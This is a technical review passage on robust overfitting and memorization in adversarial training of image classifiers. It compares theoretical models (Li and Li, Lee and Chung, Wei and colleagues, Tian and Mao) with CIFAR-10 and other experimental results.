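$$f_S(X)=f_{\text{clean}}(X)\Big(1-\mathbb{1}\{X\in B_1\cup\dots\cup B_N\}\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,\mathbb{1}\{X\in B_i\}$$

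To turn this into a network, Li and Li compute the squared distance from $X$ to each training input, which takes about $D$ parameters per input. They feed each distance to two ReLU units whose combined output is 1 inside the ball and drops to 0 across a thin shell around it.

The network in Theorem 5.9 memorizes differently, because its filters respond to the noise patch of a training input whatever the rest of the input contains. In the version of the running example where one filter has memorized everything, the signal and the noise each add 1 to the clean margin. Changing the signal patch from $10\,yw^*$ to $-9\,yw^*$ moves the input by 19, almost twice the attack radius, and gives it the signal of the opposite class. The margin is still $1-0.73=0.27$, so the network still outputs the memorized label. But moving the noise patch by only 1.5 against the filter makes the margin negative.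 The network therefore keeps the memorized label far from the training input in some directions but only very close to it in others, whereas $f_S$ guarantees the label up to the full attack radius in every direction.

Memorization also affects new inputs differently in $f_S$ and in the theorem's network. Removing an image from the training set changes $f_S$ only inside that image's ball, and all of $f_S$'s robust errors on new inputs come from $f_{\text{clean}}$. In the theorem's network, memorization stops the signal component from growing and leaves filters that respond to the noise in new inputs.

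### How steep the loss is near an image

Li and Li looked for the shape of $f_S$ in real networks. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.1, and a residual network on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. Around each image they then searched a neighbourhood of radius $r$ for the largest gradient of the loss with respect to the input,

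$$G_r(X,y)=\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le r}\big\|\nabla_X L(f(X+\xi),y)\big\|_1$$

and for the largest increase in the loss. The $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient is the rate at which the loss rises when an attacker moves every pixel in its most harmful direction. The loss can therefore increase by at most $r\,G_r$, which makes the two measurements closely related.

Around training images, both averages stay low while $r$ is below the training radius and climb steeply beyond it. $f_S$ has this shape, but so does any network that adversarial training has made robust, including one that is equally robust on new images, because the training objective does not reward robustness beyond the training radius. The curves also cannot distinguish a loss that is steep only in a thin shell, as in $f_S$, from one that is steep everywhere outside the ball. $G_r$ is a maximum over a neighbourhood that grows with $r$,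 so it cannot fall on the far side of a shell.

Comparing training images with new ones is more informative. On CIFAR-10, over the 15 passes through the training set, the average gradient within the training radius fell around training images but rose around test images. Li and Li interpret this as the network learning a ball around each training image. The network clearly treats its training images differently from new ones, which general robustness cannot explain.

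However, the growing difference need not come from further memorization. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is $\psi(z)$ times the gradient of the margin $z$. Suppose the network doubles all its outputs, which changes no classification. The loss gradient then falls to about a tenth of its value at an attacked training image with a margin of 3, but grows by a factor of 2.4 at an attacked test image with a margin of $-1$. Once the network resists attacks on more training images than test images, rising confidence alone can make the two curves diverge. Measuring the gradient of the margin instead of the loss would separate the two effects.

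These measurements are consistent with local memorization but don't demonstrate it, and they cannot detect the theorem's mechanism. Li and Li report no test for that mechanism, such as pasting the background of a training image behind the object in a new image and checking whether the output shifts towards the training image's label.

### From steepness to the robust generalization gap

Li and Li also prove a bound that connects these gradients to the robust generalization gap, measured in losses. They call the average of $G_\delta$ over the whole data distribution "global flatness", although a larger value means a steeper loss. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations the bound is

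$$\text{robust test loss}\ \le\ \text{robust training loss}+N^{-\frac{1}{D+2}}\;O\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(X,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,G_\delta(X,y)\Big)$$

The proof uses the clean test loss as a stepping stone. The robust test loss exceeds the clean one by at most $\delta$ times the average of $G_\delta$, since the attacker moves each input by at most $\delta$. To compare the clean test loss with the robust training loss, the proof replaces each training input by a cloud of points around it, about $\delta$ wide. The average loss over a cloud is no larger than the worst loss in it. Together the clouds approximate the data distribution, with an error of order

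$$\delta^2+N^{-1/2}\,\delta^{-D/2}$$

Li and Li do not explain how their rate follows from these pieces. It follows if $\delta=N^{-1/(D+2)}$, because then both $\delta$ and $N^{-1/2}\delta^{-D/2}$ equal $N^{-1/(D+2)}$. The radius must then shrink as the training set grows, but the theorem does not include this condition. For CIFAR-10, with $N=50{,}000$ and $D=3{,}072$, the formula gives a radius of 0.996 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The experiments use 8/255, or about 0.03. At that radius, the term $\delta^{-D/2}$ has more than a thousand digits, so the bound is useless.

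Even as stated, the rate is extremely weak. The factor $N^{-1/(D+2)}$ is 0.996 for CIFAR-10, and halving it would take $2^{3074}$ times as many images. The result is also only an upper bound, so a steep loss does not imply a large gap.

In the same appendix, Li and Li also claim a lower bound on the robust generalization gap. To first order, an attacker who follows the gradient raises the loss on an input by $\delta$ times the gradient's norm, so the robust test loss must exceed the clean test loss by about $\delta$ times the average norm. But this inequality compares two test losses and does not involve the training set. It bounds the gap only if the robust training loss is no higher than the clean test loss, which can happen late in training.

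On CIFAR-10, Li and Li found that the average gradient over the distribution grew much faster during training than the gradient around training images, and that the robust generalization gap grew with it. But both could rise during training without one causing the other. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared networks trained in different ways and found that a related measure, the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, did not reliably track the gap. Some networks trained on random labels even had lower curvature than networks trained on the true ones, although random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new images.

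### Training without the hardest images

A more direct test is to train one network with a set of images and another without it, then attack both on that set. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, did this with the 5,000 hardest of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. They count an image as hard if the network misclassifies it at many points during training. A network trained on all 50,000 images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the hard ones, while a network trained on the other 45,000 reached about 0%. When they repeated the experiment with the 5,000 easiest images, the network trained without them still classified a substantial share of them correctly under attack.

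The experiment demonstrates memorization in the broad sense, because the two networks differ only in whether they trained on the hard images. But the way Lee and colleagues chose the images exaggerates the contrast. If a network often misclassifies an image even while training on it, a network that never trained on it will very probably misclassify it too, so the choice of images partly explains the 0% accuracy. Lee and colleagues also left out all 5,000 images at once. Some may resemble one another, in which case leaving out only one would reduce accuracy on it by less.

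An image's memorization score, proposed by Vitaly Feldman in 2020, is the chance that a network classifies the image correctly when it trains on that image, minus the chance when it does not. Measuring this for every image would require training networks with and without each one, which Lee and colleagues consider impractical. The average score, however, can be calculated from ordinary accuracy figures. A left-out training image is equivalent to a new image, so over many training sets the average score equals robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy, apart from the small effect of training on one image fewer. If a network resists attack on nearly all its training images and on half of new ones, the average score is about a half. A robust generalization gap therefore implies memorization in this sense, and the experiment further shows that the memorization is concentrated in the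 hard images.

This differs from Theorem 5.9, in which the network memorizes every training input to about the same degree. All signal patches in Li and Li's data have the same length, so no input is inherently harder than another.

### Whether the memorization is local

Lee and colleagues also measured how removing 10,000 training images changes accuracy on the test set. They used an attack stronger than PGD.

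| Training images removed | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

A network trained without the hardest images is less accurate on clean images but slightly more robust. If memorization were as local as in $f_S$, removing memorized images would leave the robust test accuracy unchanged. So if the hard images reduce robustness because the network memorizes them, the memorization must affect its predictions beyond their immediate surroundings.

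The gain is small, though, and depends on the attack. When Lee and colleagues removed only the 5,000 hardest images, partway through training, robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 52.56% under the stronger attack but fell from 56.44% to 56.18% under PGD. At a quarter of the usual perturbation radius, removing them lowered robust accuracy slightly under both attacks.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images. The experiment gives better evidence of a wider effect. The table shows the accuracy at the end of training.

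| Treatment of the 5,000 hardest images | Clean test accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 86.82% | 46.07% |
| Random labels | 82.31% | 45.67% |
| Removed | 85.99% | 48.81% |

With random labels on these images, the network resisted attacks on new images almost as well as it did with the true labels. But its clean accuracy was about 3.7 percentage points lower than when the images were removed. If each wrong label had affected only the ball around its own image, clean accuracy would have barely changed, because very few test images lie within 8/255 of a training image. The effect of the wrong labels therefore spread to new images. This is closer to the behavior of the theorem's network, where a filter that has memorized one input's noise also responds slightly to the noise in others, although the experiment does not identify the features involved.

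### A linear model that assumes a memorization feature

To explain these results, Lee and colleagues propose a linear classifier and artificial data with a robust feature, $d$ weak features and a memorization feature. The table lists the average value of each feature, where positive values favour the correct label. Nonzero values also carry Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

| Feature | Normal image | Hard image, in training | Hard image, new |
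|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature | $\eta$ | 0 | 0 |
| Each weak feature | $\beta\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ |
| Memorization feature | 0 | $\eta$ | $\beta\eta$ |

The attacker can shift every feature by $\delta$, with $\beta\eta<\delta<\eta$. This shift can reverse the sign of a weak feature's average but can only reduce a strong feature's average, so adversarial training gives the weak features no weight. If the training set contains $m$ normal and $n$ hard images, the weights on the robust feature and the memorization feature are in the ratio $m:n$.

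With $\eta=2$, $\beta=\tfrac14$ and $\delta=1$, a classifier that predicts the sign of the weighted sum classifies a hard training image correctly under attack with probability $\Phi(2-1)$, or 84%. For a new hard image, the probability is $\Phi(0.5-1)$, or 31%, under attack and $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%, without an attack.

Lee and colleagues' model reproduces the gap because they build it into the model's definition. They assume that hard images have no robust feature, and that the memorization feature is strong during training and weak on new images. In Li and Li's model, by contrast, noise has the same distribution in training and test inputs, and gradient descent produces the memorization.

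Lee and colleagues then prove, in two theorems, that as $n$ grows, robust accuracy falls on both normal and hard new images, while clean accuracy falls on normal images and rises on hard ones. All of these changes depend on the classifier's bias, a constant that it adds to the weighted sum before taking the sign. In a normal image the memorization feature is zero, so shifting weight to that feature moves the weighted sum closer to zero but doesn't change its sign. In a hard image the robust feature is zero, and the sign again stays the same. With a bias of zero, therefore, none of the accuracies would depend on $n$. The proofs assume a nonzero bias that stays fixed as $n$ changes, even though the two classes are equally common and a bias of zero would be best for normal images. The theorems therefore do not explain why removing hard images helps a real network.

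Experiments only partly support the assumption about robust features. Standard training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave a clean accuracy of 77.60%, almost as high as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on the hardest images gave a robust accuracy of 8.68%, worse than random guessing among ten classes, compared with 39.56% for the easiest. These results are consistent with hard images containing only features that the attack can reverse. At a quarter of the perturbation radius, however, adversarial training on the hardest images reached a robust accuracy of 22.54%, so they must contain some features that survive weaker attacks.

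Hard images also seem to be useful training data at the full radius. Lee and colleagues kept them in the training set but softened their labels, moving more probability from the correct class to the other classes for harder images. Robust accuracy rose from 51.80% to 54.03%, a larger gain than from removing the 5,000 hardest images. Softening all labels equally, by about the same average amount, raised it only to 51.99%.

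### Random labels and ambiguous images

Earlier work showed that networks can memorize attacked images when there is nothing else to learn. Dong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained a large network on them with an attack radius of 8/255. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the clean loss when the predictions on a clean image and its attacked version differ. The network reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Since the labels were random, it can only have done this by memorizing them.

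Ordinary adversarial training with PGD failed to converge on random labels. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients: a small change in the network's weights also changes the perturbations, so the gradient can jump from one step to the next. Training did converge when they started with the loss on clean examples and gradually shifted to the loss on perturbed ones. Li and Li's objective also includes a clean term, but in their model it helps the network learn the true feature, whereas with random labels there is no true feature and the term helps the network memorize.

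This result shows that a network can memorize under attack, at least with a suitable training method, but not how much it memorizes when the labels are true. Dong and colleagues suggest that memorization with true labels comes from one-hot labels, which assign all the probability to a single class. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack can push them to a point where full confidence in either class is inappropriate. A network that still has to fit the one-hot label must memorize it.

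Dong and colleagues offer two observations in support. Robust accuracy on new images does not decline late in training if the perturbation radius is small, and the same images are hard for two networks trained from different random starts. When the researchers ranked all training images by their loss under attack, the rank correlation between the networks (Kendall's coefficient) was 0.85, which means that more than nine in ten pairs of images were in the same order in both rankings. Difficulty thus depends mostly on the images and not on the random initial weights. But both observations are indirect evidence, because they would also hold if hard images lacked features strong enough to survive the attack, whether or not their labels were too confident.

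Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured an image's difficulty by its average loss under attack over all of training. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images were ambiguous, and some were mislabeled. They adversarially trained networks on the 10,000 easiest images, 10,000 random images or the 10,000 hardest. Robust test accuracy declined during training on the random images but not on the easiest, and training on the hardest failed. With the full training set, the network fitted the easy images first. Later, the loss on the hardest images fell fastest while robust test error rose. This timing is consistent with harmful memorization, but it cannot show that fitting the hardest images caused the rise in test error.

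Reducing the influence of hard images is a stronger test. When Liu and colleagues gave hard images less weight in a fast version of adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 44.48% to 46.15%, which supports the view that fitting these images does harm. But they also found that adding harder images to the training set could improve robustness if training stopped early enough, so the harm comes partly from how closely the network fits them.

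Their main theorem describes what a close fit requires. It gives a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change with the input. For a network with $M$ parameters, and up to a logarithm and a constant that depends on the data, the bound is

$$\frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{ND}{M}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the variance of the label given the input, plus a term that grows with the perturbation radius, minus the mean squared training loss. When the training loss is lower than the label variance, the network must fit the randomness in individual labels, and the theorem shows that this requires a steep function. The classifier $f_S$ is an extreme case, since its output must change across the edge of each ball.

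The theorem's lower bound is far too small to account for the networks in the experiments. For the networks trained on 10,000 images, which have about 11 million parameters, the formula gives about 0.013 with $\gamma=1$. Liu and colleagues could compute only upper bounds on the actual Lipschitz constants. At a radius of 8/255, these were about 145,000 for the network trained on the easiest images and 5.7 million for the one trained on the hardest. This ordering agrees with the theorem, but the true constants could lie anywhere between the lower and upper bounds.

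## Comparing the theory with robust overfitting curves

Experiments that leave out or relabel training images can show that a network memorizes, but they give little information about when. Learning curves show the timing by plotting a network's accuracy against the number of epochs, or passes through the training set.

### Robust accuracy over a training run

Rice and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training. With other datasets and attacks, it also peaked and then declined.

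| Dataset and radius | Robust test accuracy, peak | Robust test accuracy, end | Clean test accuracy, at peak | Clean test accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
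| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In four of the six rows, clean accuracy rises slightly while robust accuracy falls. We expect this from Theorem 5.9, since memorized noise hardly affects the output on new clean inputs. ImageNet does not fit, because its clean accuracy fell by 13.5 points. That run is also the least reliable, because Rice and colleagues continued training a robust network that others had released, and its final accuracies fluctuated by about ten points between epochs.

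Most of the difference between clean and robust accuracy exists before robust accuracy begins to decline. When its robust accuracy peaked, the CIFAR-10 network in the second row misclassified 43.2% of attacked test images and only 13.9% of clean ones, a difference of 29 points. By the end of training the difference was 38 points, so the decline accounts for less than a quarter of it. Explaining the decline is therefore not enough to explain CGRO.

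Stopping early avoids the decline. Rice and colleagues trained a smaller residual network, held back 1,000 training images, and kept the version of the network that did best on those images under attack. Its robust test accuracy was 53.1%, almost matching the 53.3% of the best version in the whole run. Penalizing large weights, masking out parts of the images and blending pairs of images all gave lower robust accuracy at the end of training than early stopping did. Ordinary adversarial training with early stopping also slightly outperformed the best published result of TRADES with the same network architecture, 57.7% to 56.6%. Much of the apparent progress since the original method had come from early stopping.

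The curve is easy to reproduce. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, used the same schedule and found a peak of 47.8% at epoch 108 and a final value of 42.5%. Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, used a PGD attack with only three steps, and their robust test error also began to rise after epoch 100. Lee and Chung (2026) show another such curve.

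### The shape of the curve

Theorem 5.9 does not predict a peak. In the running example, the random initial weights already respond more strongly to the noise than to the signal that remains after the attack. Noise therefore determines the predicted label throughout training, and robust test accuracy stays near 50%, the level of random guessing between two classes. Real networks do much better than guessing. The CIFAR-10 network still reached 48.6% after its decline, whereas guessing among ten classes would give 10%. It must have learned features that survive the attack, which the theorem's data do not contain.

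Lee and Chung's model does allow a rise and a fall. Besides the case without unlearnable samples, they analyse training sets in which a few inputs carry their label in a second feature, to which the network cannot respond. Training then goes through these steps:

1. By step $T_0$, the network has learned the first feature. Inputs with that feature get large margins and almost stop influencing the weights.
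2. The unlearnable inputs still have a high loss, so they keep pushing the filters towards their own noise.
3. By step $T_1$, the network has memorized the noise of at least one of them. An attacker who may change every patch can now add that noise pattern to a new input and outweigh the feature.

The theorem concerns the end of training, where the robust test error is at least $\tfrac12-o(1)$. But between $T_0$ and $T_1$ the network has the feature and little memorized noise, so its robust accuracy should be high. Up to logarithmic factors, this period ends at

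$$\frac{T_1}{T_0}=N\left(\frac{\alpha}{\sigma\sqrt d}\right)^3$$

times the number of steps needed to learn the feature, or 400 times in the running example.

Lee and Chung also tested the mechanism on photographs. They first identified CIFAR-10 training images that every one of their networks misclassified under attack, even when the network was at its most robust. They then substituted these unlearnable images for up to 20% of the images that every network had learned. Robust test accuracy deteriorated more during training when they replaced a larger share. Because they changed the training set themselves, this is stronger evidence than a decline that coincides with memorization. However, the experiment used far more unlearnable images than the theorem allows, which is at most on the order of $\log d$. The theorem also predicts that robust test accuracy will fall to the level of guessing,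 whereas the CIFAR-10 network lost eight points.

Neither model explains why the decline starts after a cut in the learning rate. Both $T_0$ and $T_1$ are proportional to $1/\eta$, so progress in the models depends on the sum of all step sizes so far. In Rice and colleagues' schedule, the first 100 epochs contribute $100\times0.1=10$ to this sum, the next 50 contribute 0.5 and the last 50 contribute 0.05. Measured this way, about 95% of training is over before the decline begins. If the networks behaved like the models, the first cut would slow memorization tenfold. The stability bound of Xiao and colleagues has the same problem, because it also grows with the sum of the step sizes.

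The models may fall short here because they leave out random batches. With large steps, the differences between batches keep moving the weights around, which could prevent them from fitting details of individual images. Smaller steps would let them fit those details. This is a conjecture, but some of Rice and colleagues' other runs are consistent with it. On SVHN they started with a learning rate of 0.01, and the decline began before any cut. With $\ell_2$ attacks it began after only nine epochs. The ImageNet network in the table declined while the learning rate stayed at 0.001. On CIFAR-10, schedules that lowered the rate gradually gave smoother curves, but these still declined and had lower peaks. A low learning rate thus seems to matter more than a sudden cut.

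### Perturbation radius

Li and Li's model predicts that the attack radius determines whether the network memorizes. In the running example, where half of the loss is on attacked inputs, the network fits those inputs through the true feature if the attack leaves 20% of the signal, and through noise if it leaves 5%. Robust overfitting should therefore be absent at small radii and appear as the radius grows.

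The CIFAR-10 curves of Wei and colleagues for radii of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 agree with this. Robust test accuracy declines only slightly at 2/255 and more severely at larger radii. This change with radius is more gradual than in the model, where a single feature is either learned faster than the noise or not. Photographs contain many features of different strengths, so increasing the radius would disable them one after another.

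Beyond 8/255, the decline becomes smaller again:

| Training radius | Epoch 10 | Peak | End | Decline in points | Decline as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.9% | 47.8% | 42.5% | 5.3 | 11% |
| 12/255 | 29.8% | 38.7% | 34.1% | 4.6 | 12% |
| 16/255 | 23.8% | 31.3% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 10% |

This reversal also has a counterpart in the theory. As the attack comes closer to erasing every feature, the network approaches the case in Theorem 5.9, where robust test accuracy never rises and so cannot fall. The last column suggests that little else changes, since the network loses about a tenth of its peak accuracy at all three radii. The smaller declines mostly reflect lower peaks.

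However, noise memorization is not the only possible explanation for the dependence on radius. Dong and colleagues' explanation, that networks memorize images whose labels are too confident, also predicts a weaker decline at small radii, as does Wei and colleagues' own explanation.

### Training set size

More training data should delay memorization in both models. The noise in one input affects only that input's share of the gradient, which is $1/N$. $T_1$ is therefore proportional to $N$, while $T_0$ does not depend on $N$. Each gradient step uses the whole training set, so a step is an epoch. A training set ten times as large should therefore take ten times as many epochs to memorize.

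Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled photographs from another collection to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with labels from an ordinary classifier. Peak robust accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.8%. It did not decline severely afterwards, but it varied a lot between epochs and averaged only 52.9% over the last five. Adding data was the only remedy in their comparison that clearly improved on early stopping, and it did so only when combined with early stopping.

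The missing decline is consistent with the models, which predict that with eleven times as many images, memorization would happen long after a run of ordinary length ends. But the extra images also gave the network more examples of features that carry over to new images, and almost any theory predicts that this helps. A longer run would better distinguish these explanations. The decline should appear after roughly eleven times as many epochs if more data only delays memorization, but not at all if the data let the network fit the training set through real features.

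Images from generative models also improve robustness, but Wei and colleagues note that using them takes a lot of data and computing. Even the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies about a quarter of attacked test images. Determining whether such models still memorize would also require their accuracy on attacked training images.

### Network size

Li and Li varied the size of the network. On CIFAR-10 they trained a 34-layer residual network at four widths, with a radius of 8/255:

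| Width factor | Robust training accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.19% |
| 2 | 79.82% |
| 5 | 97.37% |
| 10 | 99.57% |

Li and Li trained progressively larger versions of a small convolutional network on MNIST with a perturbation radius of 0.3. The three smallest versions reached a robust training accuracy of only 11.7% because they gave the same answer for every digit, while the two largest reached 99.3% and 99.5%. With ordinary training, the same small networks classified clean images accurately. Li and Li report that the robust generalization gap stayed large at first as the networks grew, then gradually narrowed in the largest ones.

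These results agree with Li and Li's analysis of parameter counts, in which fitting an attacked training set takes a larger network than classifying clean images does. They show that about $ND$ extra parameters are enough, which is 154 million for CIFAR-10. The widest network has only about 46 million weights and still fits nearly every attacked training image, so fewer can be enough in practice.

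However, the experiment is a poor test of Theorem 5.9. In the running example, a single filter can memorize all 50 training inputs, so memorization doesn't require a wide network, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the gap to narrow in very large networks.

Lee and Chung's counts of unlearnable images suggest that this is because larger networks have fewer images that they can fit only by memorizing them. For each network design, they trained 60 networks with different methods and random starts, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified under attack. There were 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2 (a small network designed for phones), 5,217 for an 18-layer residual network and 1,559 for the widest 34-layer one.

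If that fully explained the decline after the peak, the decline should be weaker in larger networks. Rice and colleagues found a large decline at every width they tried, even though wider networks had higher robust accuracy at the peak and at the end. Longer training and greater width both let a network fit more complicated functions, but only longer training reduced robust accuracy. Lee and Chung's theorem is consistent with this result, since a few unlearnable inputs are enough to cause overfitting, but their experiments suggest that the number of such inputs matters.

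Theorems about what networks can represent do not settle the matter either. Shi and colleagues, who constructed large networks that avoid robust overfitting, conclude that the necessary size depends on how smooth the target function is, and that some robust generalization gap is inevitable. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a lower bound on the gap for data with random labels. Let $s^2$ be the average variance of the label given the input, $\hat R$ the clean training loss (squared error) and $L$ the fastest rate at which the network's output can change. The gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is then at least

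$$s^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+L\delta\big)^2$$

The test loss of any network is at least $s^2$, because no network can predict the random part of a label. On a training input, an attack of length $\delta$ can move the output by at most $L\delta$. A larger network may be able to fit the training set with a smaller $L$, which increases the guaranteed gap. On CIFAR-10, ambiguous and wrong labels are probably too rare for this bound to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

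### A rival explanation: features that classes share

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to the network relying less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help a network rule out the other eight classes of CIFAR-10, but they also raise the output for "truck" when the image shows a car. This does not matter much early in training. Once the loss is low, however, the network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have, which lowers its robust accuracy on new images.

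To measure this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the network's last hidden layer contributes to the output for the correct class, averaged over the attacked test images of that class. This gave one list of contributions per class, and they summed the positive cosine similarities between every pair of lists. At a radius of 8/255, the total was 16.7 at epoch 10, 25.6 at the peak of robust accuracy and 9.0 at the end of training. It also fell after the peak with $\ell_2$ attacks, on two other datasets and in a small vision transformer. At 2/255, where there is little overfitting, it hardly changed.

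The explanation also fits the timing of the decline, because a cut in the learning rate usually lowers the training loss quickly. But the measurements show only that similarity and robust accuracy fall together. Noise memorization could produce the same pattern, because the contributions for different classes are less likely to resemble each other when a network relies more on details of individual training images.

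Wei and colleagues support their explanation with a linear model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one feature with each of the other two classes. A feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and one that is absent equals zero. The classifier gives weight $w_1$ to each class's own feature and weight $w_2$ to the shared ones. Adversarial training sets $w_2$ to zero when the radius exceeds

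$$\delta_0=\frac12\Big(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\Big)$$

while $w_1$ stays positive for every radius up to $\mu/2$. A second theorem shows that raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ makes an attacked input more likely to score higher for its own class than for any one given rival.

But a correct classification requires beating both rivals at once, and here the conclusion can reverse. Let $E$ be the input's own feature, and $C$ and $C'$ its two shared features. The classifier withstands every allowed attack when

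$$w_1(E-2\delta)+w_2\big(\min(C,C')-2\delta\big)>0$$

The smaller of the two shared features has mean $\mu-\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. The second bracket is therefore negative on average exactly when $\delta>\delta_0$, and in that case a small positive $w_2$ lowers robust accuracy. For example, with $\mu=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.45$, raising $w_2$ from zero to $w_1$ increases the chance of beating one given rival from 58% to 61% but reduces the chance of beating both from 58% to 45%. In this model, training drops the shared features only at radii where giving them a little weight would lower robust accuracy.

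The model has no training set either. It minimizes the expected loss over the whole distribution, so it cannot reproduce accuracy rising on training images while falling on new ones. Wei and colleagues say that the network also memorizes its training images, so their explanation supplements noise memorization more than it replaces it.

Both explanations can account for why soft labels reduce robust overfitting. Wei and colleagues credit the shared features that soft labels preserve, while Lee and Chung credit a weaker pressure to memorize. Training on only two classes would be a better test, since shared features, as Wei and colleagues point out, cannot affect the result of a two-class problem. If robust test accuracy still peaks and then declines in a network that learns only to tell cars from trucks, the loss of shared features cannot be the cause. In a simulation that Lee and Chung ran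 on artificial data with two classes, robust test accuracy does collapse, but photographs still need the same test.

### A rival explanation: unstable attacks

Tian and Mao look for the cause in the attack. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so where the gradient is close to zero, a tiny change in the weights can reverse the direction in which the pixel moves. Two almost identical networks can therefore train on quite different perturbed images. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 8/255, the Euclidean distance between two perturbations can be as large as $2\delta\sqrt D\approx3.5$.

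Tian and Mao call this sensitivity the expansiveness of an attack. For two weight vectors more than a distance $c$ apart, it is the largest possible ratio

$$q=\frac{\text{distance between the two perturbed inputs}}{\text{distance between the two weight vectors}}$$

They then build expansiveness into a bound based on algorithmic stability. Write $q_{\text{test}}$ and $q_{\text{train}}$ for the expansiveness of the attacks used in evaluation and in training. The expected gap is at most

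$$\big(L_x q_{\text{test}}+L_\theta\big)\frac{2L_\theta}{N\beta}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Big(2+\frac{\Gamma q_{\text{train}}}{\beta}\Big)^t+2\delta\sqrt D\,L_x\,Q$$

$L_x$ and $L_\theta$ limit how fast the loss changes with the input and the weights, $\Gamma$ and $\beta$ do the same for the gradient, and $Q$ is the probability that two networks whose training sets differ in one example end up very close together. If the evaluation attack's expansiveness stays bounded no matter how close the networks are, the last term disappears and the bound shrinks like $1/N$. With PGD's sign function, the bound approaches a constant.

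Like the earlier stability bounds, this is only an upper limit, and it is far too large to be useful. The sum contains $2^T$, which exceeds $10^{30}$ after 100 steps. The bound also does not explain the timing of robust overfitting, since it does not depend on the learning rate as long as every step size is at most $1/\beta$.

The experiments are more persuasive. Tian and Mao replaced the sign function with $\tanh(\gamma x)$, which changes smoothly from $-1$ to $1$, and found smaller generalization gaps when the change was more gradual. However, the smooth attack is also weaker, and networks trained with it may fail against ordinary PGD even on their training images. A weaker attack resembles one with a smaller radius, and a smaller radius also reduces overfitting. To separate the two effects, one could enlarge the radius of the smooth attack until it raises the training loss as much as ordinary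 PGD does. If the gap is still smaller than with ordinary PGD, stability reduces overfitting independently of attack strength.

The sign function cannot be necessary for robust overfitting, because Rice and colleagues also observed it with $\ell_2$ attacks, which normally rescale the whole gradient instead of taking its sign at each pixel. Tian and Mao prove that a wider family of attacks similar to PGD is also highly expansive, so their explanation may extend beyond the sign function.

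Noise memorization can occur even when the attack is stable. In Li and Li's model, the attack stays the same once $U$ is positive, so its expansiveness is zero, but the network still memorizes its training inputs.
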